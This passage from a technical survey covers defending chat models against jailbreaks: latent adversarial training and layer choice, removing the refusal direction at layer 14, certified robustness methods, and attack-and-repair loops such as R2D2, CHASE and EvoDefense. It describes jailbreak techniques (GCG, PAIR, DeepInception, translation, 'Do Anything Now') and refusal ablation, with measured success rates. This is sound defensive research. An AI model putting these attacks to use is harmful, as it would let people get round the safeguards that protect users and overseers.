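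Ouyang and colleagues edited layers 29 and 30 of Mistral-7B and layers 30 and 31 of Llama-2-7B-chat. On Mistral, the average harmfulness of answers under the GCG attack fell from 3.88 to 3.22 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the attack success rate rose from 41% to 59%. Under PAIR, harmfulness fell from 4.42 to 3.65 and the success rate rose from 62.5% to 75%. The edited model may have complied more often but given less harmful details. On Llama-2, the success rate fell slightly under GCG and PAIR but rose from 62% to 70% under DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes.

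The score may explain the weak results. The model's final step is designed for the last layer's hidden state, so agreeing words become easier to detect near the end of the network. A high score may show only where compliance becomes detectable, after earlier layers have already determined it.

### What latent training does to refusal

Measuring a layer before and after training can also show how the training works. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions trained further, one under embedding attacks and the other with untargeted latent adversarial training at layer 4.

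They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each model and compared the hidden states at layer 14 within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the latent-trained model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

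Abbas and colleagues then tried to disable refusal. They calculated a refusal direction $\hat r$, the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, and removed it from every hidden state $x$:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused. A higher figure means that the model was more robust.

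| Model | Its own refusal direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent-trained | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Latent training made the model slightly more robust to removal of the original model's refusal direction, but not to removal of its own. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance, but when each model's own direction was removed, the embedding-trained model was clearly more robust than the other two. Removing the latent-trained model's direction was also the most effective attack on all three models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that latent training gives the model a more precise representation of refusal, which also makes refusal easier to find and remove.

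This attack requires access to the model's hidden states, so it does not show that the latent-trained model is weaker against prompts. The experiment also used only one model, and the harmful and harmless instructions may have differed in topic and style as well as harmfulness. Even so, the result may explain why steering still worked on the latent-trained Llama-3 model that Mishra and colleagues tested.

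Removing the refusal direction was most effective at layer 14 in all three models. Training at layer 4 therefore changed how the model represented refusal ten layers later, without moving that representation to a different depth.

### Whether the methods agree

A more direct way to choose a layer is to train against attacks on each one and compare the results. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports this test on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Training against attacks on a single layer between 8 and 16 reduced the attack success rate most, while training against attacks on the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. Training against attacks on the embeddings and four hidden layers together reached the same attack success rate in fewer steps than training against attacks on any single layer.

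| Source | What it measures | Models | Layers it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Failures when noise enters at a layer | Six language models with 28 or 32 layers | One between 9 and 27, depending on the model |
| Gopal and colleagues | How much a layer amplifies an attack | Image classifiers | Scattered, such as 34, 41 and 48 in ResNet-50 |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Encoders, decoders and image models | Last for encoders, first for the others |
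| Ouyang and colleagues | Probability of agreeing words | Two chat models with 32 layers | The last few |
| Abbas and colleagues | Refusals after removing the refusal direction | Llama-2-7B-chat, with 32 layers | 14 |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Robustness after training at one layer | Qwen3-8B | 8 to 16 |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Noise that enters at layer 9 passes through every layer above it, so a high success rate there may reflect a weakness at layer 20. The toxic score shows where agreement becomes visible, and criticality shows where the effect of an attack grows. A layer identified by any of these measures is not necessarily the best one to attack during training.

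Intrinsic dimension is meant to identify the layer most vulnerable to attack. For decoders it points to the first layer, where attacks were much less effective in the experiment on Qwen3-8B. Altinisik and colleagues measured other decoders, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they give developers of chat models little reason to rely on intrinsic dimension.

For chat models, the evidence favours training the early and middle layers over the last few, but it doesn't identify a single best layer. In the three instruction-tuned models that Gu et al. trained, the worst layer was originally between a third and just over halfway through the network. The low-rank correction from He et al. worked poorly in a late layer of Pythia-1.4B, possibly because the attack had already spread through most of the network by that point.

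### From weak layers to real prompts

A layer's measured weakness matters most directly when the kind of disturbance used to measure it also occurs once the model is in use. For example, developers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing both the weights and the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 25.7%, without any jailbreak.

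The method scores each layer by how much the loss on safety examples rises when noise is added to that layer's weights alone or when they are quantized. After ordinary safety training, it makes a few further updates to the highest-scoring layers. In the 4-bit model, safety training reduced the success rate to 14.7%, and the further updates reduced it to 12.3%. Choosing layers by this score worked at least as well as using scores designed for pruning (removing unimportant weights). The gain is modest, but the score measures sensitivity to the same kind of disturbance that developers want the model to withstand.

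The link to jailbreaks is much weaker. Of Gu and colleagues' six models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the highest worst-layer rate before training, yet it complied with fewer AdvBench requests than four of the others. Training reduced its worst-layer rate by 32 points, the most of any model, but its success rates on the two sets of ordinary harmful requests fell by less than 4 points. Six models are too few to rule out a connection, but these results do not suggest a strong one. They fit Che and colleagues' finding that latent attacks did not clearly predict the success of prompt attacks on models trained to refuse.

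Gu and colleagues also combined their noise with GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests and the combination on 93%. The 93% counts a request as a success if the attack worked with noise at any of the 32 layers, so the combined attack had 32 chances on each request. Noise alone reached 96% by the same measure, so GCG may have added nothing, and the increase from 14% to 93% is weak evidence that fragile layers help prompt attacks succeed.

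A fairer test would follow the comparison that Gopal and colleagues made for image classifiers. Developers would train separate copies of a chat model against attacks on high-scoring layers, random layers and evenly spaced layers, keeping the number of layers and the total attack strength the same, and then test every copy with held-out jailbreaks. A layer score would be worth using only if the copy trained against attacks on high-scoring layers resisted those jailbreaks better than the others.

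## What can be proved about a layer

Every layer-wise success rate depends on the attack used. If noise at layer 14 never makes a model comply, a better attack there still might. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, even though the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them with tailored attacks. A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated bound will succeed, even one that nobody has tried.

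Attacks and certificates approach the worst case from opposite sides. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, express this in terms of the loss:

$$L(\text{best attack found})\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L\;\le\;L(\text{proved limit})$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, but the true maximum can still be large when that side is small. Certified training instead lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the true maximum.

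### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, and the rest of the network computes the safety margin $2a-b-1$. The model refuses a harmful request if the margin is positive. Here the margin is 0.5, so the model refuses.

If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.1, the most harmful change lowers $a$ to 0.9 and raises $b$ to 0.6, which leaves a margin of 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The model therefore refuses at all of the infinitely many hidden states in the allowed region, although we calculated the margin at only one.

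If each number can move by $\epsilon$, the margin falls by at most $3\epsilon$, so the certificate holds for $\epsilon$ below 0.5/3, or about 0.167. If $\epsilon$ instead limits the overall length of the change, as in most latent attacks, the margin falls by at most $\sqrt5\,\epsilon$ and the limit is about 0.224. A certified bound therefore means little unless the measure of size is given with it.

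A random search of the same region might find a lowest margin of 0.24. That would prove only that the worst margin is at most 0.24, so there could still be a harmful answer somewhere in the region.

### How bounds loosen with depth

The calculation was exact because the margin depended on the hidden state in a simple, linear way. In a real network, many layers lie between the hidden state and the answer. The cheapest way to deal with them is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value that each number in a layer can take, then uses those ranges to do the same for the next layer. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$, the lowest values are

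$$\underline z=W^{+}\,\underline h+W^{-}\,\overline h+c$$

where $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ are the lowest and highest inputs, $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. Swapping $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ gives the highest values.

Suppose the example has another layer, which computes $p=a+b$ and $q=a-b$, and then a second, which computes $r=p+q$ and $s=p-q$. These layers only rearrange the two numbers, and the final step still produces the same margin. The true worst case is therefore 0.2 throughout, but the interval calculation gets steadily worse:

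| Extra layers | Margin | Ranges when $a$ and $b$ can move by 0.1 | Lowest margin according to intervals | Largest change certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2a-b-1$ | $a$: 0.9 to 1.1; $b$: 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| One | $0.5p+1.5q-1$ | $p$: 1.3 to 1.7; $q$: 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Two | $r-0.5s-1$ | $r$: 1.6 to 2.4; $s$: 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.083 |

The error arises because the method treats $p$ and $q$ as independent. The lowest $p$ requires $b=0.4$ and the lowest $q$ requires $b=0.6$, so they can't occur together. After two extra layers the method can no longer certify a change of 0.1, even though no such change is harmful, so a failed certificate is not evidence of an attack.

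In larger networks, bounds computed layer by layer can be very loose. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives an example with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and random weights. Under small input changes, one output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85, but naive layer-by-layer bounds put it between −11.68 and 13.47, a range over 600 times as wide.

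Wong and Kolter's own method draws a tighter region around everything the network can output. The region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, so its worst point is much easier to find. If no point in the region changes the answer, no allowed input does either. The region includes outputs that no input can produce, so the method may raise false alarms, but it never misses a real attack within the bound.

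Most of the looseness comes from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is certain to stay on one side of zero, ReLU behaves like a straight line and adds no looseness to the bound. If the input can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the neuron is called unstable, and the method must enclose the bent line in a triangle with an area of $\tfrac12|l|u$. With a range from −1 to 2, for example, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.67 when the input is zero, although the real output is zero.

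Training can make a network easier to certify by keeping its neurons stable, but this usually makes it less accurate. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared certified training with ordinary adversarial training on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher on clean images and up to 15 points higher under AutoAttack. The gap grew as the perturbation bound increased. Certified training gave the more robust classifier only on handwritten digits with a separate limit on the change to each pixel. The comparison under attack somewhat favours adversarial training, because AutoAttack can miss failures that would have to be counted in a proof. Even so, a developer who wants a certificate can expect a weaker model.

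### Convex layer-wise adversarial training

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, tried to keep the accuracy of adversarial training and still end with a proof. Their method, convex layer-wise adversarial training (COLT), applies the sequential kind of layer-wise training to small image classifiers:

1. The first stage is adversarial training with PGD on the image itself.
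2. The program freezes the first layer. For each training image, it then computes a convex region that contains every hidden state the frozen layer can produce from an allowed version of the image.
3. PGD searches this region for the hidden state with the highest loss.
4. The outer update trains the remaining layers to classify that state correctly.
5. The program freezes the next layer, computes a new region there and repeats the search and the training, until it reaches the end of the network.
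6. A separate program, the verifier, tries to prove for each test image that no allowed change alters the answer.

The regions are zonotopes, which have the form

$$C(x)=\{\,c+Ae \;:\; \text{each number in } e \text{ lies between } -1 \text{ and } 1\,\}$$

where $c$ is the centre and the columns of $A$ are directions in which the state can move. In the worked example, the state after one extra layer is

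$$(p,q)=(1.5,\,0.5)+e_1(0.1,\,0.1)+e_2(0.1,\,-0.1)$$

Here $e_1$ stands for the change in $a$ and $e_2$ for the change in $b$. The margin becomes $0.5+0.2e_1-0.1e_2$, whose lowest value is 0.2, the exact answer. The zonotope records that $p$ and $q$ depend on the same two changes, information that is lost with intervals. The zonotope is also easy to search. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack as a series of gradient steps on $e$, with each entry clipped to between −1 and 1 after every step.

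De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out the full training objective. Its main part at stage $j$ is

$$\min_{\theta^{j}}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{h\in C_j(x)}L\big(f^{j}(h),y\big)+\rho_j\sum_k\max(0,-l_k)\,\max(0,u_k)\Big]$$

where $f^{j}$ is the part of the network that is still learning and $\theta^{j}$ are its weights. The sum runs over the neurons of the next layer, whose inputs range from $l_k$ to $u_k$. Each term is zero for a stable neuron and twice the area of the triangle for an unstable one, so this penalty keeps the next region tight. The number $\rho_j$ sets its strength.

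COLT's attack resembles latent adversarial training, but the two methods choose the region to search differently. Sheshadri and colleagues picked a perturbation bound for each hidden layer by trial and error. In COLT, the bound on the image determines the region at every later layer. This region contains all the hidden states that an attacker could cause, plus some that no image produces. The network must handle these extra states too because the verifier cannot distinguish them from real ones, although training on them would be wasteful if the aim were only to stop attacks.

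The lower layers must be frozen for the same reason. If they kept learning, the region would move while the upper layers trained on it.

The final proof starts with fast methods and uses slower ones only if those fail. The last resort, according to Xu and colleagues, is an exact solver that treats up to 50 unstable neurons as on-off switches. Fifty switches have about 10¹⁵ possible settings, but the solver can discard most of them without checking them. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days, according to the code page of SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), where COLT was developed.

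A network trained with COLT, Balunovic and Vechev's method, correctly classified 78.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images. The verifier proved that 60.5% of the test images were classified correctly and would still be if every pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. The best competing method at the time reached 71.5% and 54.0%. With a bound of 8 levels, a change that is still hard to see, COLT's figures were 51.7% and 27.5%.

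### Whether training layer by layer helped

Xu and colleagues reran COLT on a four-stage network and tested it after each stage. They also attacked the hidden state at the third layer with PGD.

| Stages completed | Images that withstood the attack on the third layer | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 59.6% |

The later stages added almost 20 points to the certified share of images. They also narrowed the gap from 7.5 points to 2.5 between the share that the attack failed to break and the share that the verifier could certify. But each stage also added 200 passes through the training data, so the table does not separate the benefit of attacking deeper layers from the benefit of training for longer.

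The gain also depends on how good the first stage is. Xu and colleagues added a term that makes the network's output more stable around images it misclassifies. The network then reached 54.1% after the first stage and 62.8% after the fourth, so the later stages added less than half as much as in plain COLT.

Fan and Li found something similar with AdvIBP, which minimises both sides of the inequality at the start of this section, one a loss from attacked images and the other a loss from interval bounds. When the two gradients agree, the weight update follows a direction between them. When they conflict, the update prioritises one loss and avoids increasing the other. The attack loss takes priority if the current attack is strong enough, and the interval loss otherwise.

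AdvIBP can then continue layer by layer, attacking hidden states. Fan and Li report that this increased the certified share, but that training on attacked images alone was already competitive and most of the improvement came in the first two layers. They also warn that a low loss under latent attacks does not make the enclosing region tighter, so they train on the interval bounds directly.

With a bound of 8 levels, AdvIBP certified 33.4% of the images, compared with COLT's 27.5%. With a bound of 2 levels, AdvIBP did worse, certifying 48.3% compared with COLT's 60.5%. The networks and verifiers differed, so these figures compare whole systems and are only weak evidence about the layer-wise part. The additional stages take a lot of computation. Fan and Li trained for 3,200 passes per layer on CIFAR-10, and their largest network took about six days on four graphics processors.

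De Palma and colleagues removed the stages. Their method, IBP-R, attacks images within a bound at least 1.6 times as large as the one it aims to certify, and penalises unstable neurons in every layer at once. With a bound of 2 levels, it certified 61.97% of the images and had 78.19% accuracy, in less than a third of COLT's training time. Its certified share was slightly higher than COLT's, which may be due to a newer verifier, but the result makes it hard to argue that a network must be trained layer by layer to be certifiable. They add that COLT is difficult to set up because each stage needs its own penalty strength and training bound.

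The sequential schedule worked for image classifiers, but most of its benefit seems to come from keeping neurons stable and training on hard examples, both of which developers can do without freezing any part of the network.

### Randomised smoothing at a hidden layer

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without tracing bounds through the network. It adds separate random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each one, and returns the most common answer. If one answer is much more common than the others, a small change to the input cannot alter the result, because the noisy copies of the original and changed inputs overlap heavily.

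Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, add the noise to a hidden state instead. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer is certain to stay the same for every change to the hidden state shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

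where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius is about 0.32.

This guarantee covers only the layers above the noise. Zeng and colleagues point out that it is useless by itself, because attackers change the image and not the hidden state. If the lower layers can turn an image change of length 1 into a hidden change of length at most $K$, a certified radius of $R$ at the hidden state becomes $R/K$ at the image. With $K=4$, the radius of 0.32 shrinks to 0.08. To avoid this loss, they build the lower layers from operations that never increase distances, so that $K=1$.

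Smoothing at a hidden layer saves time because the program runs the lower layers only once per image. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$, certifying an image took 7.9 seconds instead of 11.2, and the average certified radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444. Adding the noise at a deeper layer reduced the time to 6.1 seconds and the radius to 0.387. Restricting the lower layers also reduced accuracy without noise from 93.15% to 86.92%, and to 79.40% in the deeper version.

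The guarantee is probabilistic because the program can only estimate $p_A$ from samples, usually more than 100,000 per image. A correct certificate rules out every successful attack within the radius. If the program estimates $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so on average up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer, so it would not hold if developers ran the network once without noise to save time.

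*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) notes that smoothing scales to larger networks than convex regions do, but that the extra computation for each answer makes it unsuitable for some uses. That computation would be a severe burden for a chat model. Smoothing also relies on counting how often each answer occurs, so it needs a small set of possible answers. It could certify a choice between refusing and complying, but not the wording of a reply.

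### What carries over to language models

Researchers have also used the arithmetic of bounds to verify small transformers that classify text. Attention makes the bounds loosen faster because it multiplies uncertain numbers together. If two numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can lie anywhere between 0.81 and 1.21, and the next layer multiplies such ranges again. The proofs usually cover small changes to word embeddings, and, as with CAT, the changed embeddings rarely correspond to another word.

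Guarantees against word substitutions apply to real text. The researcher lists the replacements allowed for each word, draws a box around their embeddings, and computes interval bounds from the box. If a sentence has ten words and each has five permitted forms, one calculation covers all 9.8 million versions. But the proof covers only the listed replacements, so it doesn't apply to a request that someone has reorganised, translated or put into a story, which is how many jailbreaks work.

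Erase-and-check gives a guarantee against added tokens and needs no access to hidden states. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. A safety filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, none of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens can get it through.

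This guarantee is exact and holds for a chat model of any size, but it has four limits. It depends on how accurately the filter judges plain requests. It fails against rewording, because no version then contains the original text. It also requires many more checks if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For example, removing up to 3 tokens from a prompt of 20 produces 1,351 versions. Finally, more checks mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts.

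None of these guarantees comes from latent adversarial training. Fu and Wang's theorem describes a much simpler model, and He and colleagues' theorem assumes a level of accuracy that training does not guarantee, so neither is a certificate for a chat model.

### From a certified layer to prompts

Suppose a developer did certify a region $C$ of hidden states at layer $l$ of a chat model. The certificate would cover a set of prompts $P$ only if every prompt in the set produced a hidden state inside the region:

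$$\{\,h^{l}(x') : x'\in P\,\}\subseteq C$$

COLT satisfies this condition because it computes the region from the allowed images. A region drawn around one prompt's hidden state, with a bound chosen by trial and error, is not guaranteed to contain the hidden state of any other prompt.

In the worked example, the certified region extends 0.167 in each direction from (1, 0.5). One rewording of the request might produce the state (1.3, 0.9), where the margin is 0.7 and the model refuses. Another might produce (0.8, 0.9), where the margin is −0.3 and the model complies. Both states lie outside the region, so the certificate cannot be used to determine whether the model refuses at either one.

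A developer could try to meet the condition by starting from the prompts, as the proofs about word substitutions do. The region would then have to contain the hidden states of every token in every allowed prompt, whatever the prompt's length. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to phrase a harmful request. A region large enough to cover many of them would probably make the model over-refuse, as in the toy case with one hidden number.

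Proofs are also harder for a chat model than for a classifier, because a classifier gives one result while a chat model writes many tokens, each of which adds new hidden states. Even if a proof shows that the model begins with a refusal, the model may still comply two sentences later.

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model layer by layer to obtain a robustness certificate. The network in Xu and colleagues' test of COLT had three convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 250 neurons, whereas Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, with thousands of numbers per token in each. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that certified training with convex regions does not scale even to ImageNet. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that users may expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness even where certificates exist.

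A certificate also applies only to one fixed set of weights. If developers attack the certified model, find a weakness outside the bound and train on it, they must verify the new weights.

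## Rounds of attack and repair

Most developers attack the model again after retraining it, because they have no robustness certificate to recompute for the new weights. They collect the new failures and train on those as well. Each cycle of attack and training is called a round.

A round is much larger than the inner attack that runs within every training step. The program uses the perturbations from an inner attack for one weight update and then discards them. In a typical round, the attacker works against one fixed version of the model until it has found hundreds or thousands of successful attacks. The developers then train the model on those attacks for many weight updates before the next round.

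### Choices in building a loop

The attacker can be a fixed algorithm such as GCG, a group of people, or another language model. A fixed algorithm produces new attacks against each version of the model but always searches in the same way. People can invent new kinds of attack, but they are slow and expensive. An attacker model works quickly and can also learn new kinds of attack if developers train it alongside the defender, though it may end up repeating a few of them.

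Developers also choose whether to keep attacks from earlier rounds. If they train only on the newest ones, failures they had already fixed may return. But old attacks can't replace fresh ones, because they target weaknesses that the current model may no longer have. This is probably why MixAT gave much weaker protection when all its attacks were generated in advance.

Developers may train the chat model, a filter that screens its inputs or outputs, or a separate model that writes safety instructions for it. In each case, they need to test the defender on held-out attacks, because the success rate of the attacker used in training can fall even if the defender remains weak against other attackers.

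### People as attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe an early loop at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model continued short stories, and a classifier blocked any continuation that introduced an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The team ran three rounds, each with a different attack:

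1. Contractors wrote misleading passages by hand, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far and measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval, 31 to 67 minutes). Contractors could still break every version, so recording only whether they succeeded would have shown no progress.

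Ziegler and colleagues also tested the attacks written for each classifier on all the others. The final classifier caught many of the passages that earlier versions had missed. Passages that got past the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had missed rather than caused.

The times depend on who is attacking. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. Human attacks also take longer as the defender improves. At 26 minutes each, finding another 3,000 failures would take 1,300 hours.

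### R2D2's pool of evolving attacks

R2D2 automates the attacker with GCG and has no separate rounds. Mazeika and colleagues keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful answer that it is meant to produce. Training repeats these steps 500 times:

1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. It updates the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The two loss terms have the same form as those that Sheshadri and colleagues later used with hidden-layer attacks.
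3. The same update includes ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.
4. After every 50 updates, the program resets 20% of the pool, because the attacks would otherwise become too similar.

The program returns to each prompt about once every 22 updates. By then the model has changed, but GCG continues from the old string, which takes far less computation than starting again. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

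The resulting model was much more robust to GCG than the best existing chat models. GCG's success rate was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 30.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Renewing the attacks during training had kept them effective but had not changed their type. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and its relative TAP, which explores several rewordings at once.

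### Attackers that learn

Many recent loops train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes several prompts for the same harmful request, the defender answers them, and a judge scores the answers. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attack $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the successful attacks and −0.58 for the others. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and that request provides no training signal for the attacker.

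A weak attacker can stall against a strong defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the attacker alone first, then alternating ten training steps for the attacker with ten for the defender. Jailbreaks from the public WildJailbreak collection succeeded against the finished defender 21.8% of the time with this head start and 32.1% without it, although the results varied widely between runs. Training against a larger attacker also helped, with a success rate of 21.2% for a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 31.7% for one half that size.

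*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for such loops. It treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Harmful answers give the defender a negative score, and a plain refusal scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the defender's average score must be at least zero, since it could always refuse. If any prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could use that prompt every time and push the score below zero, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The defender therefore answers every prompt safely at equilibrium, at least according to the judge.

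Real training may not reach an equilibrium. The argument also assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt that works better, but an attacker that has stopped trying new approaches may never find one.

### CHASE: three rounds with held-out attacks

Like Akhondzadeh and colleagues' work on Adversarial Self-Distillation, *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results after every round. Its attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model that starts without jailbreak examples, and its defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models' trained weights carry over from round to round.

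The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for how well the answer fulfils the original request. An attacker that turned a harmful request into a harmless one would get an answer but almost no reward. The successful attacks become training data for the defender, which first learns by GRPO to prefer refusals. At that stage it refuses only 48% of the attacks, so the team collects the defender's best refusals and trains it to imitate them, along with helpful answers to ordinary questions.

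The tests used 200 harmful requests and five attack methods that were absent from training: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, persuasion, and translation into languages such as Zulu. Harmfulness scores range from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific answer. The last three rows of the table cover the 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
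|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| PAIR | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.278 |
| AutoDAN | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| Translation | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.104 |

The average fell by 43% in the first round, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. The defender was clearly improving against attacks it had not trained on, but after three rounds it still failed to refuse more than half of the PAIR prompts. The translation attack became more effective in the first round and stayed that way.

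The results are less favourable against the loop's own attacker, which Markasserithodi and colleagues retrained in each round against the defender from the round before. The share of its prompts that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average harmfulness of the answers fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Judged by refusals alone, the defender would seem to be getting worse. Between the defenders from rounds 1 and 2, harmfulness fell by 40% under the held-out attacks but by only about a tenth under an attacker retrained for each defender. An attacker that adapts can apparently undo much of the gain from a round of repair.

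The first round already made the defender much less useful. It answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These figures are for the first-round defender only, so it is unclear how much the later gains further reduced its usefulness.

### EvoDefense: rounds that leave the weights alone

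*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "round" differently, to mean one attempt at getting a safe response from a chat model. A classifier passes suspicious requests to a guard model, which writes instructions telling the chat model how to respond safely. Another model scores the response from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the guard reads its failed attempts and writes better instructions, and the chat model tries again. No model's weights change during these rounds.

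Li and colleagues tested up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds on four open-weight chat models with 320 harmful requests. Averaging their results over the four models and five attacks gives the following success rates:

| No defence | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the benefit of repeating the process came with the second round, and some results later got worse. On Qwen-7B-chat, AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds its own library of strategies, succeeded 4.4% of the time after one or two rounds, 6.6% after five and 5.3% after ten. The rise from 4.4% to 6.6% is only seven requests, so it could easily be chance.

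The attacks in this test were also fixed. The team prepared them against the undefended chat models and did not change them as the guard revised its instructions. The plateau therefore shows how quickly the guard finds suitable wording, but it does not show whether repeated attack and retraining would level off.

An earlier training phase updates the guard's weights, but never the chat model's, using pairs of better and worse instructions collected while the guard defends against GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo. Adding TAP attacks to the training is closer to a round of repair in the usual sense. On Gemini 3 Flash, this reduced TAP's success rate from 10.3% to 3.1%. It also reduced PAIR's success rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, although PAIR attacks were not in the training data.

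### How the attacks lose variety

GRPO rewards whatever already works, so an attacker may use one successful approach more and more until it stops trying others. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this in their loop and suggest that it explains why their best defender still failed against 24% of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules. Two methods for making the attacker's word choices more random did not solve the problem, because an attacker can vary its words while repeating the same strategy.

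Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the change in three runs of a similar loop. In each of 12 rounds, the loop updated the attacker twice and the defender once. Before each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests.

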